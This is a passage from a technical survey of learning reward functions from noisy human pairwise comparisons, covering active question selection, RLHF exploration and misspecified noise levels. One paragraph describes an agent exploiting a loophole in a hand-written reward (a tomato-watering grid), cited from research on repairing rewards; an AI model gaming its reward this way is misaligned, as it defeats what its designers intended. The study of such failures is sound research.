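The person compares options 2 and 3 once, and options 1 and 2 in the other n − 1 comparisons. The many comparisons between options 1 and 2 determine the weight on feature 2 very precisely, but the estimated weight on feature 1 depends on a single answer. With probability 27%, the person mistakenly picks option 2 over option 3, which makes the estimated weight on feature 1 positive. Either option 1 or option 2 then has the highest estimated reward, whatever the estimated weight on feature 2, and choosing it gives at least 1 unit less reward than choosing option 4.

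Adding more comparisons between options 1 and 2 doesn't reduce the expected loss from picking the top-scoring option, which stays near 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that it stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1. The average error in the theorem still shrinks toward zero, because the one bad comparison has a weight of only 1/n. The design is artificial, since a sensible learner would not ask one question a thousand times and another once. This problem is much more realistic with thousands of features, where nobody can check that the comparisons have tested each one.

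Zhu and colleagues' remedy is *pessimism*. The learner finds all weights consistent with the answers at a chosen confidence level, computes each option's lowest reward over these weights relative to a reference option, and picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. Options 1 and 2 have low worst-case rewards because the weight on feature 1 could be very negative. Option 4 depends only on feature 2, whose weight the answers determine accurately. In this example, the loss of the pessimistic choice shrinks like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model works partly for the same reason, by keeping the trained model near responses that people have compared.

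### An experiment with noisier labels

A simulation offers some evidence of how extra noise affects a complete training process. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for learning a correction to a flawed, hand-written reward function from pairwise choices. In one test environment, an agent should water all the tomatoes in a small grid. Because the tomatoes look watered whenever the agent visits the sprinkler, the hand-written reward has a loophole, and an agent trained on this reward never waters them all.

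The simulated labeler follows the softmax rule with a temperature T, so β is proportional to 1/T. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 did not change the agent's performance. Doubling T from 1 to 2 lowers a 90% chance of a correct label to 75%, and the agent performed worse.

These results fit the calculation for the running example, where dividing β by 1.1 raises the number of answers needed per question from 670 to only about 750, while halving β nearly triples it. But the experiment is a weak test of the theory, because it covers one small environment and measures how well the trained agent waters tomatoes, not how accurate the learned reward is. It also doesn't show how many more labels would make up for the extra noise.

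### Checking whether an estimate is stable

In practice a learner knows neither β nor the true weights, and has to judge stability from the same answers that produced the estimate. Standard errors from J⁻¹ are the easiest check, since the fitting program has already computed J. They can also be used to estimate roughly how many answers are needed. The thirty answers give a ratio of 2.6 with a relative standard error of 62%, and because standard errors shrink like 1/√n, reaching 10% should take about 38 times as many answers, or 1,150. The same calculation with the true weights gives about 660, so a forecast from a small pilot can be far off.

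Standard errors mislead in two situations that Kuchelmeister and van de Geer review. One is when there are many features for the number of answers. In a simulation by Candès and colleagues with 500 observations, 200 features and no real effects at all, the usual formulas gave distorted p-values. The other, which Hauck and Donner described in 1977, is when choices are very consistent. The usual *Wald test* divides a weight by its standard error and treats a large result as strong evidence that the weight isn't zero. But for a very consistent chooser the standard error grows faster than the weight, as in this example with 100 answers to a single question:

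| First option chosen | Estimated weight | Weight divided by standard error | Twice the gain in log-likelihood over a zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 times | 2.2 | 6.6 | 74 |
| 99 times | 4.6 | 4.6 | 127 |
| 100 times, program stops at 10 | 10 | 0.7 | 139 |

Under the Wald test, the unanimous answers provide no evidence that the person likes the feature. The last column gives the *likelihood-ratio* statistic, which compares the fit with and without the weight. This statistic increases with each additional choice of the first option, as it should, so it is the better test when some choices are lopsided.

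*Resampling* relies less on the normal approximation. The learner draws n comparisons at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, and refits the weights, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the refitted weights estimates the sampling error. Recording the direction and length of the weight vector separately is useful, because one can be stable while the other is not. If several answers come from the same person, the learner should resample people instead of answers, since a person's answers tend to be similar.

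When the thirty answers are redrawn within each question, about 5% of the resamples are separated and so have no finite estimate. Dropping these would understate the uncertainty about β, and including the length at which the program stopped would make the average meaningless. Reporting the median, the percentiles and the share of separated resamples avoids both problems.

Resampling recorded answers leaves out every other source of variation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reran their entire process, including the choice of trajectories, the simulated labels and the starting values of the networks. They used three random seeds at first, then added six more. At each stage they dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the rest. They resampled the nine runs 50,000 times to get 95% intervals. Rerunning everything takes more computation, but it is more useful for anyone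 who plans to train an agent on the learned reward.

A *learning curve* shows whether more answers are still helping. The learner fits the model to growing portions of the data and tests each fit on held-out comparisons. Accuracy is a poor measure because it can't exceed the person's consistency. Even with the true weights, a learner would predict only 80% of this person's answers to the three questions. The average log-likelihood of the held-out answers is more sensitive. According to the classical theory that Chardon and colleagues summarize, for large n it is about d/(2n) lower than it would be with the true weights, whatever the value of β.

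With two features, the shortfall is about 0.03 after 30 answers and 0.003 after 300. The curve would look flat after 300 answers, but the ratio of the weights would still have a standard error of 15%. Predictions can stabilize well before the weights do, so a learner who cares about the weights should track them directly. A simple way to do this is to split the answers randomly into two halves, fit each half, and measure the angle between the two sets of weights. In large samples, this angle is typically about twice the error of the estimate from all the answers.

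Small remaining errors in the learned reward can have large effects on a trained agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the performance of several rival methods fell or fluctuated as they received more preferences, because slight changes in the learned reward led to very different behavior. When the reward is meant for training an agent, the learning curve should therefore also show how well the agent behaves, judged by something other than the learned reward.

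## Choosing which comparisons to ask

The bounds so far apply to comparisons that are fixed in advance or drawn at random. A learner who chooses each comparison based on earlier answers can often need fewer of them. Each answer adds p(1−p) x xᵀ to the Fisher information, so a good comparison has an uncertain answer (p near 1/2) and a large feature difference x. The right balance between the two depends on whether the learner is estimating the direction of θ or its length.

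### The most informative comparison

We can split the feature difference into x = a·w + b·u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w. The reward gap is then a and the log-odds are βa, so b has no effect on the choice probability p.

Turning θ toward u by a small angle changes the log-odds by βb times that angle, so the information about the direction is β²b²p(1−p). This is largest when the two options are equally good (a = 0, which makes p(1−p) equal to 1/4) and differ as much as the available options allow (b is as large as possible).

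Changing β by a small amount changes the log-odds by a times that amount, so the information about the length is a²p(1−p). Writing z = βa for the log-odds turns this into z²p(1−p)/β². Its logarithm has the derivative 2/z − tanh(z/2), which is zero when

z tanh(z/2) = 2.

The positive solution is z ≈ 2.40, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time. The maximum is 0.44/β². This is why the learner needed the fewest answers at log-odds of 2.4 in the earlier table for a single repeated question.

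For the person in the running example, with θ = (ln 3, ln 9), the information per answer is:

| Question | First option chosen | Direction, b²p(1−p) | Length, a²p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of feature 1, or nothing | 75% | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or nothing | 90% | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or 1 of feature 1 | 75% | 0.34 | 0.038 |
| 2 units of feature 1, or 1 of feature 2 | 50% | 1.25 | 0 |
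| 4 units of feature 1, or 2 of feature 2 | 50% | 5 | 0 |
| Two identical options | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second question is within about 1% of the best possible for estimating the length, but it is nearly useless for estimating the direction. If the learner roughly knew β, thirty answers to the fourth question would give the direction a standard error of under 4 degrees, compared with about 12 degrees for the thirty answers analyzed earlier. The answer to the question in the last row is as unpredictable as possible, but the learner gains no information from it because x is zero.

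The best question compares two options that tie, but finding such a pair requires knowing w. Practical methods therefore keep a distribution over the possible weights and pick the question that looks best on average over that distribution.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing the question that is expected to eliminate as much of this distribution as possible. The procedure has five steps:

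1. Draw a large sample of weight vectors from the current belief.
2. For each candidate pair, average the probability of each answer over the sample. Call the averages m₁ and m₂.
3. Multiplying the belief by the probability of the first answer, without rescaling it, leaves a total of m₁. That answer removes a volume of 1 − m₁, and the other removes 1 − m₂.
4. The answers have probabilities m₁ and m₂, so the expected volume removed is m₁(1−m₁) + m₂(1−m₂) = 2m₁m₂. Pick the pair for which this is largest.
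5. Ask the question, update the belief and start again.

The method looks only one question ahead because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed to converge. Their proof uses *submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns in which a question removes less volume the more questions have come before it. Because of this property, looking one question ahead removes nearly as much volume as the best sequence would. In simulated driving, the method approached the true reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively.

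In 2019, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that the objective has a serious flaw. Because m₁ + m₂ = 1, the product 2m₁m₂ can't exceed 1/2. If the two options are identical, every weight vector gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so m₁ = m₂ = 1/2 and the objective reaches its maximum. With K options, the same argument gives a maximum of 1 − 1/K, which K copies of one option attain. (The printed proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, while the procedure averages first. The result holds either way.)

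This also weakens the guarantee, because removing volume quickly doesn't prove that the method is learning quickly. Ten questions about identical options remove 99.9% of the volume, but after rescaling, the belief is exactly what it was at the start. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck at a local optimum before it finds the useless global one.

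### Information gain

Their alternative is to maximize the *information gain*, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty about the weights. Write h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) for the uncertainty, in bits, of an answer with probability p. The information gain is then

h(average of p over the weights) − average of h(p) over the weights.

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the possible weights because the true weights are unknown. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person would find the question easy.

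Suppose the learner considers θ = (ln 3, ln 9) and θ = (ln 9, ln 3) equally likely.

| Question | First option chosen, under each θ | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical options | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or 1 of feature 1 | 75%, 25% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 2 units of feature 2, or 2 of feature 1 | 90%, 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 unit of feature 2, or nothing | 90%, 75% | 0.29 | 0.03 |
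| 1 unit of each, or nothing | 96%, 96% | 0.07 | 0 |

Volume removal scores the first three questions equally, while information gain ranks a question with identical options last. According to Bıyık and colleagues, information gain takes the same order of computation as volume removal.

The preference for easy questions fades as the belief narrows, and information gain then agrees with the earlier result that ties are most informative about direction. If v is the remaining variance of θ·x, the gain for a narrow belief is approximately p(1−p)v/(2 ln 2), which is largest when the odds are even and the options differ greatly in uncertain directions. Early on, the plausible weight vectors give such different predictions that a question can split them evenly and still be easy for the person. Later, all the plausible vectors predict something close to a tie on the chosen questions, so the questions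 get harder.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a guarantee for information gain. If sampling error is ignored and the set of questions is finite, the one-step-ahead method gathers at least 1 − ε times the information of the best sequence after asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Reaching 95% of the information, for example, takes three times as many. But the proof uses a theorem about sets of questions chosen without seeing any answers. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, including Bıyık, write that no guarantee is known for the method, and that the usual objectives lack the stronger form of diminishing returns that an adaptive learner needs.

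### "About equal" answers and when to stop

A person who sees no real difference can be given a third answer, "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold δ for the smallest difference the person notices:

P(first) = σ(θ·x − δ), P(second) = σ(−θ·x − δ),

and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 0 this is the ordinary softmax model. With δ = 1, the person answers "about equal" 46% of the time at a tie, 22% at log-odds of 2 and 4% at log-odds of 4. The answer is informative in itself, because it suggests that θ·x is near zero. When Bıyık and colleagues threw these answers away, learning slowed in three of their four simulated tasks.

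The learner can estimate δ along with the weights. In simulations where each person's δ was drawn at random between 0 and 2, a learner that wasn't given δ still did better with the third answer than without it.

Questions take up people's time, so the learner also needs a rule for stopping. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured in bits, and stop when no available question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty. Their proof again uses diminishing returns. Asking a question later yields no more information, on average, than asking it now, so if no single question is worth its penalty, a longer sequence of questions isn't either.

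This proof also covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the rule could stop too early, because a question that isn't worth asking on its own can still help choose the next one.

To use the stopping rule, someone also has to decide how many bits of information a minute of a person's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues set the penalty for asking questions by finding where the learning curves for 100 simulated people flattened out. On 100 new simulated people, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest.

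### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two objectives on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm reaching past an obstacle. The last three have four features each. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors, simulated softmax answers, and selected questions from 500,000 random pairs. They measured *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. An alignment of 0.9 means an error of 26 degrees, and 0.99 means 8 degrees.

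Information gain improved alignment faster on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" answer. It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the lower-reward option. The table gives averages per simulated person, with the number of "about equal" answers in brackets:

| Task | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal, "about equal" allowed | Information gain, "about equal" allowed |
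|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 (11.4) | 1.1 (6.3) |
| Driving | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 (11.0) | 1.7 (9.0) |
| Tossing | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 (10.7) | 1.3 (8.8) |
| Robot arm | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 (11.3) | 1.6 (9.1) |

The reduction in errors was concentrated in the early questions, as the argument about a wide belief would predict.

The researchers then tested 15 people on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 on a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced each one. People rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they were also less likely to report that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behavior learned from their answers to those questions. Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so the study couldn't measure alignment.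 The participants had also ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers, which probably made them less noisy than ordinary users.

### Asking in batches

Choosing each question separately can be slow. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* proposed choosing several at once in 2018. In later experiments by Biyik and colleagues, choosing questions separately took between 36 seconds per question (driving) and 146 seconds (a swimming robot), while choosing them in batches of ten took about 3 seconds per question. Batches also let several people answer in parallel.

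The ten questions with the highest individual information gain are often near-copies of one another. Checking every possible batch isn't feasible, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200. Biyik and colleagues' best method uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favors varied sets. For two questions with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the value of the pair is proportional to

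q₁² q₂² (1 − s²).

A pair of questions that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.95 has a value of 0.10. Replacing one of them with a question that scores 0.7 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the value to 0.47. The method builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that increases the value most. A simpler method, *successive elimination*, finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain.

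Biyik and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks with three to six features. For each task, they used 100 random weight vectors and asked each simulated person 60 questions, or 90 for the lunar lander task, which has six features. The determinantal method performed best on every task except the lunar lander, where successive elimination did. The simulated people never made mistakes, so these results show how well the methods cover the space of questions but not how they handle noise.

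When questions are chosen in a batch, none of them can be based on the answers to the others. The resulting loss of efficiency is easiest to calculate for two features and a person who makes no errors. The only unknown is then an angle, and each answer shows which side of a boundary it is on. Ten questions asked one at a time can narrow the range of angles to 1/1,024 of its original width, but ten chosen together can only narrow it to 1/11. Sixty questions in batches of ten would therefore achieve as much as 21 asked one at a time. The experiments don't isolate this loss, because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of movements and did poorly on two tasks when that search failed.

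Biyik and colleagues also had ten people answer 150 questions per task, in batches chosen by successive elimination with volume removal. Judged by watching the resulting behavior, about 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving and about 100 to learn tossing. One participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

### Learning the behavior instead of the weights

Different weights often lead to the same best action, so an answer can be very informative about w without changing what the robot does. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) proposes choosing questions by their effect on behavior. The learner computes the best path for each of many sampled weight vectors. It then looks for two plausible weight vectors where the best path for one would perform very badly if the other were the true one, and asks the person to compare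 their best paths.

Researchers compared this method with information gain over ten questions, repeating each experiment 200 times with simulated people. The main measure was how much worse the learned path was than the person's best path.

| Task | Result | Chance of a correct answer (maximum regret, information gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | About equal by the end | 94%, 84% |
| Driving, extra features | Maximum regret near zero error by question 8; information gain stalled after question 6 | 96%, 92% |
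| Mobile robot, 19 features | Maximum regret almost always at the best path after 5 questions; information gain much less reliable | 99%, 99% |

In the 19-feature task, both methods estimated the weights equally badly, although one of them nearly always found the right path. Wilde and colleagues also tested, on the four-feature driving task, how well errors in one traffic situation predicted the quality of driving in others. The correlation was 0.92 for the error in the path and 0.28 for the error in the weights. Weight alignment is therefore a poor measure of success when the goal is good robot behavior.

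The method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, and many tasks have no such planner. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by letting the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two weight vectors behave, for example whether they rank a list of movements in the same order. The learner asks the question that maximizes the expected similarity, under f, of two weight vectors drawn from its updated belief. It can calculate this expected similarity from its current belief, without drawing new samples for every possible answer. Information gain is a special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated probability of w.

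The new objective should have the greatest advantage over information gain when the learned reward will be used in a new setting. In one experiment, 10 of the 15 features had a different distribution in the new setting. In another, the learner asked about one model of robot arm feeding a patient in order to control a different model. In a third, it asked about Reddit comments on pets' health in order to judge comments about philosophy. The new objective beat information gain in all three, by up to 85%. The comments were real, but the preferences were simulated and about 95% of the answers were correct, so the conditions were fairly easy.

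### Optimal design for reward models

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements before making them, a field called *optimal design*. A *D-optimal* design minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights, and a *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest uncertainty in any prediction. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies this approach to generative models. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum and that the user picks the best of K options according to the softmax rule.

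Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria waste questions if the aim is to predict which option in each pair people prefer. Suppose the learner's interval for the log-odds of one pair is 3 ± 2, and for another 0.2 ± 0.5. A G-optimal learner would ask about the first pair, because its interval is wider. But that interval lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which option is better. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

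half-width of the interval − |estimated log-odds|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove how much this can reduce the number of answers needed in an example with d pairs, each with its own feature. The log-odds are 1 for every pair except the last, where they are a small number ε. A rule based only on interval width needs about d/ε² answers, because it uses about 1/ε² on every pair when only the last pair needs that many. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000.

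Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm. If no pair's log-odds exceed B, the leading term in the number of questions it asks is within a factor of 1/(8σ(B)(1−σ(B))) of a lower bound that holds for any method, ignoring constants and logarithms. This factor is 1.2 for B = 2, about 7 for B = 4 and about 2,800 for B = 10, so the guarantee is strong only when no comparison is very lopsided. To keep its confidence intervals valid, the algorithm asks all its chosen questions again and fits only the new answers, which roughly doubles the number of questions. A Bayesian learner with the right model doesn't need this step, because the probability of an answer given θ is the same however the learner chose the question.

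The right criterion for choosing comparisons depends on how the learned weights will be used. A near-tie takes the most answers to resolve, but ranking it wrongly loses the least reward. The maximum regret criterion instead selects pairs where a mistake would lose a lot of reward.

### How SE-POPO copes with a large reward range

The choice of comparisons matters most when some options are far better than others. Suppose a language model's new answer beats a weak reference answer with log-odds of 8, and an even better answer beats the same reference with log-odds of 9. People would choose these answers over the reference 99.97% and 99.99% of the time, so it would take thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If people compared the two answers directly, they would choose the better one 73% of the time.

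Many training methods keep drawing one of the two answers from the original model, so the current model eventually wins almost every comparison and learns little. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces the exponential cost in earlier guarantees to this problem. Its algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent in stages:

1. In the first stage, the original model supplies the opposing answers.
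2. The model trains on the comparisons, with a bonus that encourages it to try answers that might have a high chance of beating the opponent. Earlier methods gave the bonus for a potentially high reward.
3. The resulting model becomes the opponent for the next stage.
4. The algorithm repeats this for about R stages, where R is the range of the scaled rewards.

A model that wins nearly every comparison, even against a weak opponent, must have a higher reward than that opponent by at least some fixed amount. Each stage therefore raises the opponent's reward by at least that much, and after about R stages the opponent is close to the best possible model. From then on, the comparisons that matter are nearly even, and a small error in the predicted win probability implies an error in reward at most about R times as large, instead of e^R times.

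The total number of comparisons is on the order of dR⁷/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate reward functions. This is a large improvement in theory, but R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 22. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix extends it to more general models.

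In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three rounds of training, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on held-out prompts, compared with 72.4% for a standard method without deliberate exploration and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark that corrects for answer length, SE-POPO scored 40.1, the standard method 36.1, and the earlier exploration method 38.2. A reward model provided the training feedback, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the methods learn from people's noisy choices.

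A separate experiment with the standard method tested the role of the opponent more directly. When both answers in each pair came from the current model, that model won 91.2% of comparisons against the original after three rounds. When one answer always came from the original, the current model won 89.4%, and the rewards of its answers barely changed between the second and third rounds.

### What choosing better questions cannot fix

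All these methods use an assumed model of noise to calculate which answers would be informative. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person. If β is wrong, the learner misestimates both how easy a question is and how much its answer should count. They suggest learning β along with the weights, which takes more computation. The experiments of Wilde and colleagues suggest that some errors in the model are tolerable. Their learner did well even though its model gave people an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, while the simulated people followed the softmax rule.

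Active selection can also hide a faulty noise model. A learner that asks only about nearly equal options gets no data on whether the person makes mistakes on easy questions, so it can't distinguish softmax noise from occasional accidental choices. Including a few random or deliberately easy questions guards against this with little extra effort.

Bias is another problem, especially when language models replace human judges. Suppose a judge overrates bullet points in answers about programming and underrates them equally elsewhere. Over a random set of comparisons, the two errors can cancel. If the learner selects mostly programming questions because they are more informative, the estimated weight on bullet points will be too high. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that calibrating the judge against human answers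 does not always prevent this, because the calibration holds only for the original mix of questions.

To correct for a judge's bias, Du and colleagues model the judge's log-odds as θ·x plus a bias term with its own features and weights. The learner estimates both sets of weights together, using some trusted human answers. When choosing questions, it counts only the information about θ that remains after allowing for the bias, and it gives priority to reducing errors in θ that would change what the trained model does. Du and colleagues tested 17 judges with 15 different budgets on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. Allowing for the bias when choosing questions cut the average loss from acting on the learned reward by 29.1%, compared with a design that ignored the bias at that stage. But the learner has to know which features might bias the judge.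 Du and colleagues prove that if it learns these features inaccurately from past data, it can do worse than the design that ignores the bias when choosing questions.

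## What happens when the assumed noise level is wrong

Many learners never estimate β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the standard model of pairwise choice leaves it out, which amounts to setting it to 1. The effect of an error in β̂, the consistency a learner assumes, depends mostly on what else the learner has fixed.

### When a wrong β̂ does no harm

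Suppose the learner fits a weight vector v of any length and takes β̂v·x as the log-odds. The choices determine only the product β̂v, so a wrong β̂ just rescales v. On the thirty answers from the earlier example, β̂ = 1 gives v = (0.84, 2.22) and β̂ = 5 gives v = (0.17, 0.44). In both, feature 2 counts 2.6 times as much as feature 1, and the predictions for every choice are the same.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the same tolerance in a related problem, where a learner infers a reward function from someone's actions over time. If the person follows the softmax rule and the learner knows their action probabilities exactly, any positive β̂ gives a reward function that ranks all courses of action correctly. Errors in other parameters can matter far more. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount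 rate (how much less the person values later rewards) can produce a reward function nearly at right angles to the true one.

This tolerance holds only if the rescaled reward function is among those the learner allows, a condition Skalse and Abate include in their general theorem. A learner that requires weights of length 1 violates this condition.

### Fixing β and the length of w together

Setting β = 1 and holding w to length 1 fixes the length of θ, so it assumes a particular level of noise in the person's choices.

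Jeon and colleagues restrict the weights to length 1 in one experiment because rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behavior is best. Rescaling does change how often a softmax chooser makes mistakes, but this doesn't affect their experiment, which treats each answer as a strict constraint on the weights and has no β.

With a fixed length, a wrong β̂ can bend the direction of w, even with unlimited data. Take the person from the running example, with θ = (ln 3, ln 9) and β = 2.46, and suppose the learner asks the three earlier questions (feature 1 or nothing, feature 2 or nothing, feature 2 or feature 1) equally often, forever. The most probable w of length 1 is then:

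| Assumed β̂ | Estimated w | Weight of feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Error in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | (0.00, 1.00) | feature 1 gets no weight | 27° |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.95) | 3.2 | 9° |
| 2.46 (correct) | (0.45, 0.89) | 2.0 | 0° |
| 5 | (0.53, 0.85) | 1.6 | 5° |
| very large | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.0 | 18° |

When β̂ is too low, a weight vector w of length 1 predicts choices that are closer to even than the real ones. The learner can't lengthen w, so it partly compensates by turning w toward feature 2, which the person usually chooses in two of the three questions. When β̂ is too high, the predicted choices are too far from even, so the learner turns w toward equal weights, which makes the predicted choice in the third question nearly even.

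Whether these distortions cancel depends on the mix of questions. If the feature differences are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction, the distortions cancel by symmetry, and the long-run direction is right for any positive β̂.

A penalty or prior on the length causes a milder form of the same distortion. A ridge penalty of (λ/2)‖v‖² equals (λ/(2β̂²))‖θ‖², so a wrong β̂ divides the penalty on θ by the wrong β̂². On the thirty answers, lowering β̂ from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising λ from 5 to 20, which gave feature 1 a slightly negative weight. This distortion fades as answers accumulate, unlike the one from a fixed length.

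### Too much confidence after a few answers

Suppose only two hypotheses are possible: the reward gap between two options is either +1 or −1. The truth is +1, and the person's β is 1. They pick the worse option 27% of the time, so the chance of exactly two wrong answers out of three is

3 × 0.269² × 0.731 ≈ 16%.

Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the hypothesis it supports by e^β̂. After two wrong answers and one right one, the right answer cancels one of the wrong ones, leaving one factor of e^β̂ in favor of the wrong hypothesis. A learner who assumes β̂ = 1 therefore favors the wrong hypothesis by only 2.7 to 1, while one who assumes β̂ = 5 favors it by 148 to 1.

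Both learners have the same favorite, and two more correct answers would bring both of them back to the truth. The difference matters if the learner acts, or stops asking, once it is confident. Suppose it repeats the question until one hypothesis is at least 95% probable. It then needs a certain lead of one kind of answer over the other, and the standard formulas for a random walk between two barriers give the consequences:

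| Assumed β̂ | Lead needed | Average number of answers | Learner ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 26 | 0.0006% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 13 | 0.25% |
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 5.9 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

Here, underestimating β wastes the person's time, while overestimating it leads the learner to assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer.

### The experiments of Ghosal and colleagues

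Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much harm a wrong β̂ does in practice. Their main environment is a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each color a number of points, so it has four weights, which they scaled to length 1. The learner held a probability distribution over 1,000 such candidate reward functions. This is the setting in which a wrong β̂ can do harm, because all the candidates have the same length.

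The learner could receive three kinds of feedback: comparisons between two paths, demonstrations of a good path, and a signal to stop the agent partway along a path. For each kind, the experiment had two stages:

1. In the *calibration* stage, the simulated person gave feedback on four randomly chosen reward functions that the learner already knew, five times each. The learner set β̂ to the value that made this feedback most probable.
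2. The person then gave feedback five times on an unknown reward function, and the learner used β̂ to infer it.

Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted β̂ with a default of 1 and with the true β. They mainly measured how much reward an agent loses by following the inferred reward function, scaled so that the best possible behavior scores 0 and random behavior scores 1.

When the simulated person's choices were much noisier than the default β implied, using the fitted β̂ lost far less reward than using the default, and about as little as using the true β. When the choices were more consistent than the default implied, the default did almost as well as the fitted and true values. By this measure, overestimating β reduced reward much more than underestimating it did.

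For comparisons, the fitted β̂ was off by 0.06 on average. Ghosal and colleagues call the fitting procedure highly accurate and say this accuracy is why fitting helps.

Fitting β̂ also helped with some simulated people who did not follow the softmax rule. When the demonstrator was both shortsighted and too focused on the best moment of a path, the loss was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 with an exact model of the demonstrator. Fitting β̂ did not help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. With shortsighted demonstrators, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 narrowed the gap to the fitted learner, and raising it to 5 widened the gap.

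Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then took part in a user study. Each saw five reward functions, shown as lists of points for each color, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons per function. To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β̂ to the same person's feedback on the other four, which gave 35 tests.

| Feedback | Fitted β̂ against β̂ = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Fitted did better | 0.02 |
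| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Learner chooses between the two | Fitted did better | 0.0001 |

The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six steps per second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and people answered them almost perfectly. The study is therefore decent evidence that a learner should not assume the same β for an easy task and a hard one, but it gives no evidence that fitting β̂ helps a learner that uses only pairwise choices. The p-values for the other two rows are probably also too small if the test treated the 35 results as independent, because each person supplied five.

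### Is it safer to underestimate β?

Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain, and they support this with three propositions:

1. If the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate for every β̂.
2. The learner becomes more confident as β̂ increases.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as β̂ increases.

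Most of the danger in setting β̂ too high comes from the person's mistakes. If the true reward gap is 1 and the person picks the worse option, the true weights give that choice a probability of 27% under β̂ = 1, but only 0.7% under β̂ = 5. When every candidate weight vector has length 1, the learner can't account for the mistake by shrinking all the rewards, so it shifts probability toward candidates that give the worse option a higher reward, or at least give the two options similar rewards.

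The claim that confidence rises with β̂ holds in the two-hypothesis example. For the general case, the printed proof compares only the extremes: at β̂ = 0 the learner learns nothing from the answers, and as β̂ goes to infinity it rules out every candidate that contradicts an answer. Between these extremes, raising β̂ can also lower confidence. For example, if the learner starts out 90% sure of one hypothesis and an answer favors the other, raising β̂ from 0 at first makes the learner less sure.

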